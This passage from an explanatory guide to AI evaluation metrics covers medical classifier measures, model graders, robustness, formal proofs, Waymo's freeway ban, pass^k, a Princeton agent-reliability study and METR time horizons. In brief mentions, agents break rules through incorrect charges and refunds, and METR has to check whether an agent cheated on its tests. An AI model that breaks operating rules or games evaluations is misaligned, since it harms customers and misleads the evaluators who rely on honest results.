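These are good reasons not to choose a cancer test by F-beta. F-beta is more suitable when nobody can sensibly count true negatives. When a program marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, for example, there is no natural way to count the places it correctly leaves unmarked. Van Calster and colleagues, who strongly criticize F1 for medical decisions, make no claim about such cases.

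### AUROC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's recall against its false positive rate at every decision threshold. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A detector that scores people at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that scores everyone with melanoma above everyone without it has an AUROC of 1.

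This is useful to a developer comparing two models before anyone has chosen a threshold. It doesn't help the clinic choose between Models B and C, because they could be the same software with two different thresholds. If the scores of people with and without melanoma follow two bell curves of equal width, a single model with an AUROC of about 0.97 could match the recall and specificity of either one to within a percentage point. Even with an AUROC this high, 92% of the alarms at Model B's threshold would be false.

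AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether they are accurate as probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a study of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then appear to have a risk below 1%.

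Experts disagree about which curve to use when the condition is rare. ISO/IEC considers a curve of precision against recall more suitable than the ROC curve for imbalanced data. Van Calster and colleagues argue that there are no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, since it is meant only to measure how well a model separates two groups. They also argue that the area under the precision-recall curve has no clear interpretation and changes with the base rate. This dispute matters less for the clinic than it may seem, because both areas include thresholds that no doctor would use, and a clinic with a rough idea of *w* can look directly at the few thresholds it might use.

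### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk turn out to have the disease. Calibration matters whenever someone reads the probability and acts on it, such as a doctor who tells a patient "your risk is 5%". Software that only sorts a waiting list doesn't need a calibrated model, because a miscalibrated one can still put the patients in the right order.

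The simplest check compares the total number of cases with the number the model predicted. In the ADNEX study there were 23% more malignant tumours than predicted, so the model underestimated the risk despite its good AUROC.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a more detailed measure. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap between the predicted and observed rates in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of people in it. Suppose a fourth melanoma model sorts the clinic's 10,000 people into two groups:

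| People | Estimated risk | Melanomas | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,000 | 0.5% | 18 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 82 | 8.2% |

With each group in its own bin, ECE is 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.032 = 0.0059. If the evaluator instead uses ten bins of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), everybody falls into the lowest one. The average estimate there is 0.95% and the observed rate is 1%, so ECE drops to 0.0005. This is why CEN-CENELEC requires evaluators to state the number of bins.

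The error could do serious harm, even though both figures look tiny. A clinic that refers everyone with an estimated risk above 6% would refer none of the 1,000 people in the second group, 82 of whom have melanoma. ECE also doesn't show whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues therefore prefer a calibration plot, which shows the observed rate at each level of estimated risk. An evaluator can also draw separate plots for different groups of patients.

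Good calibration isn't enough either, because a model that gives all 10,000 people a risk of 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish those with melanoma from those without it. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to make that distinction. It is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for melanoma and 0 for no melanoma, so lower is better. The model that gives everyone 1% scores 0.0099, and the model in the table scores 0.0094, about 5% lower.

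The Brier score suits a developer comparing several models on the same data. It is a poor number to give a buyer, because it has no intuitive meaning and depends heavily on the base rate. A model that predicts the base rate for everyone would score 0.0099 if 1% of people had melanoma and 0.25 if half did.

The main attraction of the Brier score is that it is strictly proper, meaning that, on average, no model can get a better score than one that gives the true probabilities. Accuracy lacks this property at most decision thresholds. When Van Calster and colleagues adjusted ADNEX's probabilities to correct the underestimation, all the strictly proper measures improved, but accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got worse. The correction had moved more women above the threshold, which caught more cancers and caused more false alarms. A developer who judged models by accuracy would have rejected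 a correction that brought the probabilities closer to the truth.

### Net benefit

None of these measures shows whether using a model would lead to better decisions than not using it. Net benefit is meant to answer that question. It starts from the risk *t* at which a doctor would act. Someone who would operate at a 10% risk of cancer accepts up to nine needless operations for each necessary one, so a needless operation must be at most one ninth as bad as a missed cancer. For *n* patients:

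net benefit = TP / *n* − (FP / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Surgeons can use ADNEX to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a threshold of 10%. At that threshold it flagged 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours among the 894 women, which gives a net benefit of 414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9, or 0.44. Giving everyone advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.43, and giving it to no one has a net benefit of zero by definition.

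The gap between 0.44 and 0.43 is easier to judge in terms of patients. Compared with giving everyone advanced surgery, using ADNEX would spare 296 women with benign tumours a needless operation, but 20 women with cancer would not get the surgery they needed. If one missed cancer is as bad as nine needless operations, those 20 misses are as bad as 180 needless operations. That is fewer than the 296 avoided, so the model is worth using.

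Doctors won't all agree on *t*. Clinicians from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues a range of 5% to 40% for ADNEX. The usual solution is decision curve analysis, which plots net benefit across the whole range. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both simple policies throughout the range, so the clinicians didn't need to settle their disagreement before deciding whether to use it.

The melanoma detectors are a harder case. The table gives net benefit as the equivalent number of melanomas found per 10,000 people with no false alarms:

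| Risk at which a doctor would refer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Refer everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0 | 70 | 58 | −102 |
| 5% | 0 | 38 | 55 | −421 |
| 10% | 0 | −20 | 49 | −1,000 |

The ranking of Models B and C reverses at a referral threshold of 3.3% risk. This is the same crossing point as before, because a doctor who refers patients at that risk accepts 29.7 false alarms per melanoma. At a 10% threshold, Model B is worse than no screening, even though it has the best balanced accuracy.

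Expected cost, a measure closely related to net benefit, is the total harm calculated earlier divided by the number of people. The two can differ because evaluators usually calculate expected cost at whichever threshold makes it lowest. For ADNEX, with a missed cancer counted as nine times as bad as a needless operation, that threshold was 6% instead of the 10% implied by the ratio, because the model underestimated the risk. Expected cost is a reasonable choice for an automatic system whose engineers will tune the threshold on local data. Net benefit is better when a doctor will see the probability and choose their own threshold, because miscalibrated probabilities can then lead to worse decisions.

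For medical models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit over the plausible thresholds, and a plot of the estimated probabilities for people with and without the disease. They advise against 15 of the 32 measures they reviewed. They require a measure to be proper, and to be either purely statistical or explicit about the consequences of errors. F1 is the only measure that fails both requirements. Their reasoning is convincing for a model that informs a medical decision. It applies less easily when nobody can say what decision will follow, because net benefit needs a threshold that reflects a decision.

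### From a problem to a metric

In image analysis, evaluators can also choose the wrong metric because they misidentify the task. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns against using metrics that count pixels when the aim is to find objects. Suppose a scan shows one tumour of 1,000 pixels and three of 10 pixels each, and software outlines the large tumour perfectly but misses the others. The Dice coefficient, a common metric for outlines, is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the predicted and true areas. Here it is 2,000 / 2,030, or 0.985, even though the software found only one of the four tumours. The small tumours it missed may matter a great deal for the patient.

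Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, offer a procedure for avoiding such mistakes. The user begins by filling in a "problem fingerprint", a structured list of facts about the problem:

- the type of task, which is classifying whole images, detecting objects, or outlining regions or individual objects
- what matters to the user, such as exact boundaries or the relative severity of different errors
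- the size and shape of the things in the image
- the data, including how rare each class is and how reliable the reference labels are
- the output, for example whether the software gives scores as well as answers

A flowchart then leads from these answers to a set of metrics, and further guidance covers how to apply them. For instance, if a hospital has several images of some patients and one of others, a plain average over images would give the patients with several images too much influence. An online tool takes users through the process.

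The melanoma clinic's task is to classify whole images. Because a missed melanoma is worse than a false alarm, the flowchart would lead to expected cost as a metric. It would normally add a metric for the melanoma class alone, then AUROC, and a calibration metric if the clinic plans to use the probabilities.

Outlining shows more clearly why the fingerprint includes the user's interests. Software that outlines a tumour for radiotherapy has to get the edge right, whereas software that follows cells under a microscope may only need the centre of each cell. Maier-Hein and colleagues point out that developers could use identical neural networks for both jobs and should still use different metrics. The choice also depends on the size of the structures, because missing one pixel of a four-pixel structure lowers the Dice coefficient to 0.86, while missing one pixel out of 400 lowers it only to 0.999.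 In their procedure, Maier-Hein and colleagues advise against overlap metrics such as Dice when structures are consistently small and the reference outlines are unreliable.

The support for Metrics Reloaded is expert agreement. A consortium of 73 experts developed it through five workshops and nine surveys, and no more than 7% of them disagreed with any part of the final flowchart. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no quantitative way to show that one set of metrics is better than another. The agreement makes an obvious mistake in the procedure unlikely, but it is unknown whether hospitals that follow it end up with better software.

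Metrics Reloaded also differs from the later review on some points. It includes F-beta among its options for classification and, for some class distributions, allows a summary of the precision-recall curve in place of AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues advise against both for medical decisions. The papers share five authors, including Van Calster, so the difference isn't due to unfamiliarity with each other's work. Part of it comes from scope, since Metrics Reloaded is also meant for biologists who count cells. For the melanoma clinic, the two papers mostly agree on using AUROC to see how well the model separates the groups, checking calibration, and basing the choice on a measure that accounts for the consequences of errors.

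### Open-ended text

All these metrics require each case to have a known right answer in a fixed form. A chatbot prompt usually doesn't have one, because many different replies can be good.

The simplest approach is to ask questions that have one short answer and count exact matches, usually after ignoring capital letters and punctuation. This takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it. It works well for multiple-choice questions, dates and product codes. But if the reference answer is "seven days", "one week" counts as wrong. An evaluator could instead search for the reference anywhere in the reply, but then "it is definitely not seven days" counts as right. It helps to read samples of both the replies marked wrong and those marked right, because exact matching can reject correct answers and searching can accept incorrect ones.

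For longer text, DIN lists several families of automated metrics in the draft of ISO/IEC 23282. Some count the edits needed to turn the output into a reference text. Others count shared sequences of words, compare numerical representations of words so that synonyms count as similar, or use a model that has learned from human ratings. Word error rate, a standard metric for speech recognition, belongs to the first family. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference. Suppose a doctor dictates "no evidence of melanoma". The transcripts "no evidence for melanoma" and "evidence of melanoma" each contain one error in four words, so both have a word error rate of 25%, even though the second reverses the diagnosis.

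A rubric deals with this by listing what a good answer must contain. For a user who asks a chatbot about a growing mole, an evaluator might give four points for advising a visit to a doctor, three for listing warning signs, two for clear language and one for politeness. A blunt answer that clearly tells the user to see a doctor gets six points, but so does a polite, clear answer that lists the warning signs and says there is no need to see a doctor. Like F1, the total hides a judgement about which errors matter. A better rubric would make the advice to see a doctor a pass-or-fail item, reported separately.

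Having people grade thousands of answers against a rubric is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a model grader. This is a language model that receives the question, the answer and the rubric and returns a verdict. The grader is itself a classifier and can be wrong, so evaluators need to test its accuracy before relying on its scores.

To run that test, the evaluator draws a sample of answers and has qualified people judge them without seeing the grader's verdicts. At least two people should judge each answer independently. If two dermatologists often disagree about whether a reply is dangerous, the rubric is probably too vague, and matching either of them closely would mean little. ISO/IEC warns that such variation can be significant in medicine. After the experts have settled their disagreements, the evaluator compares the grader with the agreed labels. Here is an example with 200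 answers:

| | Experts: dangerous | Experts: acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader: dangerous | 8 | 4 |
| Grader: acceptable | 12 | 176 |

The grader matches the experts on 184 of the 200 answers, or 92%, which is only slightly better than the 90% it would get by labeling every answer acceptable. It misses 12 of the 20 dangerous answers, so its recall is 40%.

Cohen's kappa, which ISO/IEC mentions as a way to measure agreement on labels, corrects for agreement by chance:

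kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the grader flagged the same number of answers at random. Here it is 0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.852, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.852) / 0.148, or 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It helps to compare the grader's kappa with the kappa between two experts. If theirs is 0.8, the grader is a poor substitute for an expert, but if theirs is also about 0.46, the evaluator should fix the rubric before concluding that the grader is at fault. Kappa treats the two kinds of error alike, so the evaluator should also report recall and the false positive rate.

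How good the grader must be depends on its job. If it picks out answers for experts to read, it needs high recall, and some false alarms are tolerable. If it estimates how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a mediocre grader can be enough, because the evaluator can correct for its known errors. With recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

true share = (share that the grader flags − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

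In the example, the grader flagged 6% of the answers, *r* is 0.40, and *f* is 4/180, or 0.022. The formula gives 10%, which is the experts' figure.

The correction works on new answers only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on them, which is risky to assume when comparing two chatbots. A second chatbot might also give dangerous advice 10% of the time, but in such a confident, professional tone that the grader catches only 20% of it. The grader would flag about 4% of its answers, against 6% for the first chatbot, and the second would look safer when it isn't. The evaluator should therefore have experts label a sample from each chatbot. If the grader compares two answers side by side, the evaluator should also present each pair in both orders, in case the grader favors whichever comes first.

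The ISO/IEC rule against tuning a model on its test data makes sense for graders too. Evaluators often reword a grader's instructions until its verdicts match the experts' labels. They then need newly labelled answers for the final check, because the old ones will make the grader look better than it is. They should repeat the check when they change the grading model, even if the instructions stay the same.

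## Choosing measures of robustness and reliability

An accuracy figure describes how a system did on one set of cases under one set of conditions. Robustness is how far performance holds when conditions change. Reliability is whether the system succeeds every time under stated conditions. A melanoma detector that finds lesions in sharp photographs but misses them in blurred ones has a robustness problem. For reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of an airline's customer service agent that approves a refund on three attempts and refuses the identical request on two. (An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as issuing refunds or editing files.)

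Evaluators measure robustness by deliberately changing something and seeing how much performance drops, while they measure reliability by running the same task again unchanged. Researchers don't always separate the two terms. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, count robustness as one part of reliability.

Neither robustness nor reliability makes up for poor accuracy. A program that always answers "no melanoma" is perfectly robust to blur because its answer never changes, but it misses every melanoma.

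### Which changes a robustness test covers

"Robust" means little until someone says what the system is robust to. Five common measures cover different changes:

| Measure | What changes | Uses that call for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy under natural shift | The place, period, people or equipment | A system that moves to a new site or stays in service for years |
| Accuracy on corrupted inputs | The quality of the input, through blur, noise or missing data | A system with cheap cameras, noisy microphones or careless typists |
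| Accuracy under attack | The input, which someone alters to cause an error | Fraud detection, spam filters, identity checks |
| Worst-group accuracy | The group of cases, with the lowest score as the result | A system that has to work at every site or with every camera |
| Formal proof | The input, in every possible way within a stated range | Small neural networks in safety-critical equipment |

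To measure natural shift, the evaluator tests the system on data from another hospital or a later year. Comparing recall and the false positive rate separately is important because the base rate often changes too. For example, in a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have melanoma, the accuracy of Model C from the earlier comparison would drop from 98.6% to 95.1%, even if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

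Corruption tests are cheaper because they need no new diagnoses. The evaluator takes photographs with known diagnoses and adds blur or noise at several strengths. The evaluator should report the results separately for each strength. If recall is 88% with slight blur, 84% with moderate blur and 38% with heavy blur, the average is 70%, which doesn't describe any of the three conditions. The low recall with heavy blur may not matter if the clinic's software rejects such photographs.

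To measure accuracy under attack, the evaluator searches for small changes to the input that make the system answer incorrectly. The result depends on how much the attacker may change and what they know about the system, so the report has to state both. This measure is essential when someone gains from an error, as an impostor does at a border gate. It is a lower priority for a melanoma detector, since patients rarely want to fool it.

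Worst-group accuracy is useful when a good average could hide a failure. Suppose a detector finds 915 of 1,000 photographed melanomas, but only 25 of the 50 photographed with one particular camera. Recall is 91.5% overall and 50% for that camera, the worst group. A clinic that owns that camera should use the second figure. The evaluator should choose the groups before looking at the results and make them reasonably large, since the lowest score among many small groups will often look bad by chance.

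### What a formal proof adds

A failed attack doesn't show that a system is safe, because a better attack might have worked. Formal methods can rule out every attack within a stated range. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, the draft European version of an international standard, covers how to select, apply and manage such methods for neural networks. The review of the draft closed in January 2023, and its catalogue entry lists it as still in development.

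A toy example shows how one such method works. Suppose a detector receives two numbers, the darkness of a spot (*x*) and the darkness of the skin around it (*y*), and calculates:

- *a* = *x* − *y*, or zero if that is negative
- *b* = *x* + *y* − 1, or zero if that is negative
- score = 2*a* + *b*

The detector flags any score above 0.5. For a photograph with *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 0.3, *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.1 and the score is 1.1. Suppose each reading could be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. Then *x* lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and *y* between 0.2 and 0.4. So *a* can't be below 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and *b* can't be below zero. The score is therefore at least 0.6, so the detector will flag this spot whatever the errors are within that range. This calculation covers all of the infinitely many combinations of errors without testing each one.

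The method underestimates the lowest possible score, which is 0.7 because the readings that make *a* smallest leave *b* at 0.1. If the threshold were 0.65, the method would fail to prove that the score always stays above it, even though it does. In a large network, the gap between the bounds and the true values can grow from layer to layer until the bounds are useless, which is one reason formal proof works best on small networks.

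Attacks and proofs complement each other because attacks give an upper limit on a system's accuracy under the best possible attack, and proofs give a lower limit. Suppose a detector is right about 920 of 1,000 photographs. An attack changes its answer on 250 of those 920, and a formal method proves that no attack within a stated range can change its answer on 500 of them. The detector's accuracy against the best possible attack in that range is then between 50% and 67%. The proofs hold only for that range, so a proof about small errors in brightness does not cover a photograph taken from an unusual angle.

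### Waymo and the freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has some of the best statistics of any AI system in public use. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes in a separate study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

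On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were forming a blockade. Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions.

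The order is consistent with the 82% figure, which covers only surface streets because Waymo hasn't driven enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The figure also counts only crashes, so it leaves out cars that drive into a work zone without crashing.

The figure might look just as good even if it included freeways and the crash rate were much higher in work zones. Suppose closures made up one mile in every 1,000, and injury crashes were 20 times as common per mile there as elsewhere. The overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, and the reduction would still round to 82%. To find the problem, an evaluator would need a separate measure, such as the share of closures that the cars handle correctly. The department has asked for roughly this kind of evidence. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency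 vehicles.

The choice of outcome also affects which city looks worst. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco (90%) and its smallest in Los Angeles (65%). IIHS, which counted all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, found a reduction of 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, though the sample was small. The two analyses cover different periods as well as different crashes, so they may not conflict. City officials who want to avoid injuries would look at Waymo's figures, but they would need IIHS's if they also care about blocked streets and damaged cars.

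### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures of repeated success have confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

At 90% per run, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or 43%. But a benchmark average of 90% needn't mean 90% on every task, and the difference matters a lot:

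| How the successes are spread | Average success | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on every task | 90% | Nearly 100% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | Nearly 100% | 58% |
| 90% of tasks always succeed, 10% never do | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the second row, half the tasks have a pass^8 of 1 and the other half have 0.8^8, or 0.17, so the average is 58%. The third system is the easiest to manage, because its owner can find the tasks it never completes and give them to people.

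Pass@k suits work where someone can easily recognise a success and discard the failures. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can ask for eight versions of a function and keep one that passes. Pass^k suits work where each attempt takes effect immediately, such as issuing refunds. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between automation, where nobody checks the output before it takes effect, and augmentation, where a person reviews it first. They think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable for automation.

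*AgentWorld* (2026) explains pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, which is right if they all make the same request. If each user brings a different request, drawn at random from the benchmark, the chance is 43% in every row of the table, because it depends only on the average success rate. Pass^k is therefore most useful for a recurring job, such as a monthly payroll, or for a common request that the company must treat alike for everyone.

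Evaluators estimate both measures from repeated runs. With *c* successes in *n* runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives these formulas, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

They require resetting the environment between runs. If the first attempt has already cancelled the customer's flight, the second attempt is a different task.

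The pass^k estimate is too noisy to judge a single task by. *AgentWorld* uses the example of 8 successes in 10 runs, which gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%. Nine successes would give 20%, and ten would give 100%. If the true success rate is 80%, the correct value is 17%. The formula is correct on average, so the errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of tasks. Raising the success rate to the power *k* instead is not always safe, because it assumes that runs are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real runs often aren't.

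The choice of measure can change which model looks best. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business workflow tasks, with each model attempting every task 20 times. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but a pass^20 of only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success, with 58.3%, and second on pass^20, with 46.9%. If GPT-6 Astra had the same 58.3% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only about one task in 50,000. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks, as in the third row of the table above, which helps users who can identify those tasks.

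Both measures also need a threshold for success. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives partial credit and counts a score of 0.75 or more as a pass. Changing the threshold to 0.70 or 0.80 hardly affected the ranking of models on pass^3, but raising it to 0.90 affected the ranking more. Evaluators who use partial scores should repeat the calculation with a few different thresholds.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

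Pass^k covers only whether the agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, wanted to measure reliability more broadly. They surveyed aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and settled on four dimensions with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measured them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar use of resources | Five identical runs of each task |
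| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Accuracy after the change divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC, Brier score | The agent's own confidence rating after each task |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rules, severity when the agent breaks one | A language model that read the record of each run |

The February 2026 preprint covers 14 models, and the final version covers 15, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. A wrong answer key can distort measures of predictability in particular, because it makes a confident, correct agent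 look overconfident.

For each task, the outcome consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Over five runs, a task scores 1 with five successes, 0.36 with four, and 0.04 with three. It also scores 1 with five failures, since the outcome is always the same. The preprint used a different formula, which mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The preprint's range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency is therefore out of date.

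The tracker gives the corrected results:

| Measure | Lowest of 15 models | Highest of 15 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| AUROC of the agent's confidence | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rules | 0.67 | 0.99 |

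The most accurate model had an AUROC of 0.54, so its confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing its successes from its failures. A company couldn't safely rely on that agent to ask for help whenever its confidence was low. Most models performed well despite tool faults, but rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On τ-bench, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

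Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved greatly over 24 months while reliability improved only slightly. But their overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, and most robustness scores were already above 0.9, which left little room for improvement. So a rise of 0.1 in overall reliability isn't comparable to a rise of ten percentage points in accuracy.

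The score isn't fully independent of accuracy either. Its predictability part is one minus the Brier score. An agent that always reports 100% confidence would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so that score could rise without the agent getting better at recognising its mistakes. This probably strengthens the main conclusion, because some of the small gain in reliability may reflect better accuracy. The individual metrics are more informative. For example, outcome consistency was 0.80 for the least accurate model and 0.71 for one with 71% accuracy, partly because an agent that nearly always fails is very consistent.

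The study covers two benchmarks, with one software setup for each. Its newest models came out in April and May 2026, and it doesn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The findings are a good reason to test a current agent for reliability, but they don't show how reliable that agent is.

An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so one objection is that improving accuracy will make agents reliable without separate effort. Rabanser and colleagues accept the premise but say that current agents are far from always right. In *New Paper*, their summary of the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that high-stakes autonomous work requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They acknowledge that they could be wrong about the trend and that a linear projection has agents reaching 100% reliability within three years, but they don't find linear progress plausible.

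A single overall score is also a poor basis for choosing a product, because a payroll department wants the same result every time, while a writer asking for story ideas wants variety. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because they feared averaging would hide rare disasters. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further and proposes reporting every metric separately, with minimum levels the evaluator sets before the runs.

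Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 31, 2026) asks NIST to include these ideas in its draft guide to automated tests of language models. The draft focuses on capability, and the comment recommends making reliability a separate objective. Evaluators would run each task several times, vary the wording and conditions, and record the agent's confidence. They would also report how much results varied on each task and how bad the worst failures were. The comment adds that nobody should present a single run as proof of a reliable capability. That last recommendation is the easiest to adopt, because evaluators only need to write "one run per task" next to a score.

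### METR's time horizons

Success rates are hard to compare across benchmarks because some tasks are much harder than others. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the time a human expert needs as a common scale of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task on which it should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times out of five. Both horizons measure how long the task takes a human expert, and agents typically finish several times faster when they succeed.

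METR has models attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six runs per task. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human's time, and reads both horizons off the curve. One way to write such a curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*d* / *h*)^*s*)

Here *d* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *s* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

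According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file in October 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. With an illustrative *s* of 1, its 80% horizon would be a quarter of its 50% horizon, or about 74 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be 3 minutes. This helps explain why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, the tasks would have to be very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

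Claude Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and METR has had trouble keeping up with newer models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. At that point it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The published figures are therefore more useful for following the trend up to early 2026 than for choosing among today's best models.

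The 50% horizon is a sensible choice for tracking progress, because a success curve is easiest to estimate near its middle. It can also help with work that costs little to check and retry. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent would need two attempts on average. But METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with the tasks it never completes. A manager should therefore calculate the cost per success, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines as the total cost, including failed attempts and their review, divided by the number of successes.

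The 80% horizon is better for deciding what to delegate with light supervision. One task in five would still fail at that horizon, so Metavert seems too generous in calling it the more useful figure for judging how much work an agent can do without review, at least when the work is important. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. Neither horizon can show that an agent is ready to issue refunds unattended, so an airline would need to measure pass^k on its own refund requests.

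### How many runs are enough

Running every task 20 times costs about 20 times as much as running it once, and many evaluators don't repeat their tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran 500 tasks ten times each, finds that published results too often come from a single run and rarely include the number of runs.

If the goal is only to estimate average accuracy, the objection about cost has some force, because a given number of runs usually gives a more precise average when evaluators spread them over more tasks. But a single run of each task can't distinguish between the three systems in the earlier table, which all have an average of 90%. The number of repeats depends on how rare a failure the evaluator wants to catch. This table gives the chance that an unreliable task passes every run and so looks perfect:

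| True success rate on the task | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Running each task five times, as Rabanser and colleagues did, will expose most tasks that fail one time in five but miss most that fail one time in 20. For failure rates below 1%, even 20 runs per task help little, and a company would need to run thousands of trials or monitor the agent in use.

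The runs may take less time than the work around them. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check whether the agent cheated. Some of this work is unavoidable in reliability testing, because a crashed server can look like an unreliable agent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which also uses five runs, excludes those that fail because of the test equipment.

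Evaluators can also save money by repeating some tasks more than others. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious. But if the aim is to find the share of tasks that succeed 20 times out of 20, a task that has failed once needs no more runs. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 tasks five times each and 200 pass every time. Running only those 200 another 15 times gives the same result as running every task 20 times, with 5,500 runs in total instead of 10,000. If that is still too expensive, the evaluator can reserve the extra runs for tasks where one failure would be costly, such as issuing large refunds.

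## Choosing measures of fairness

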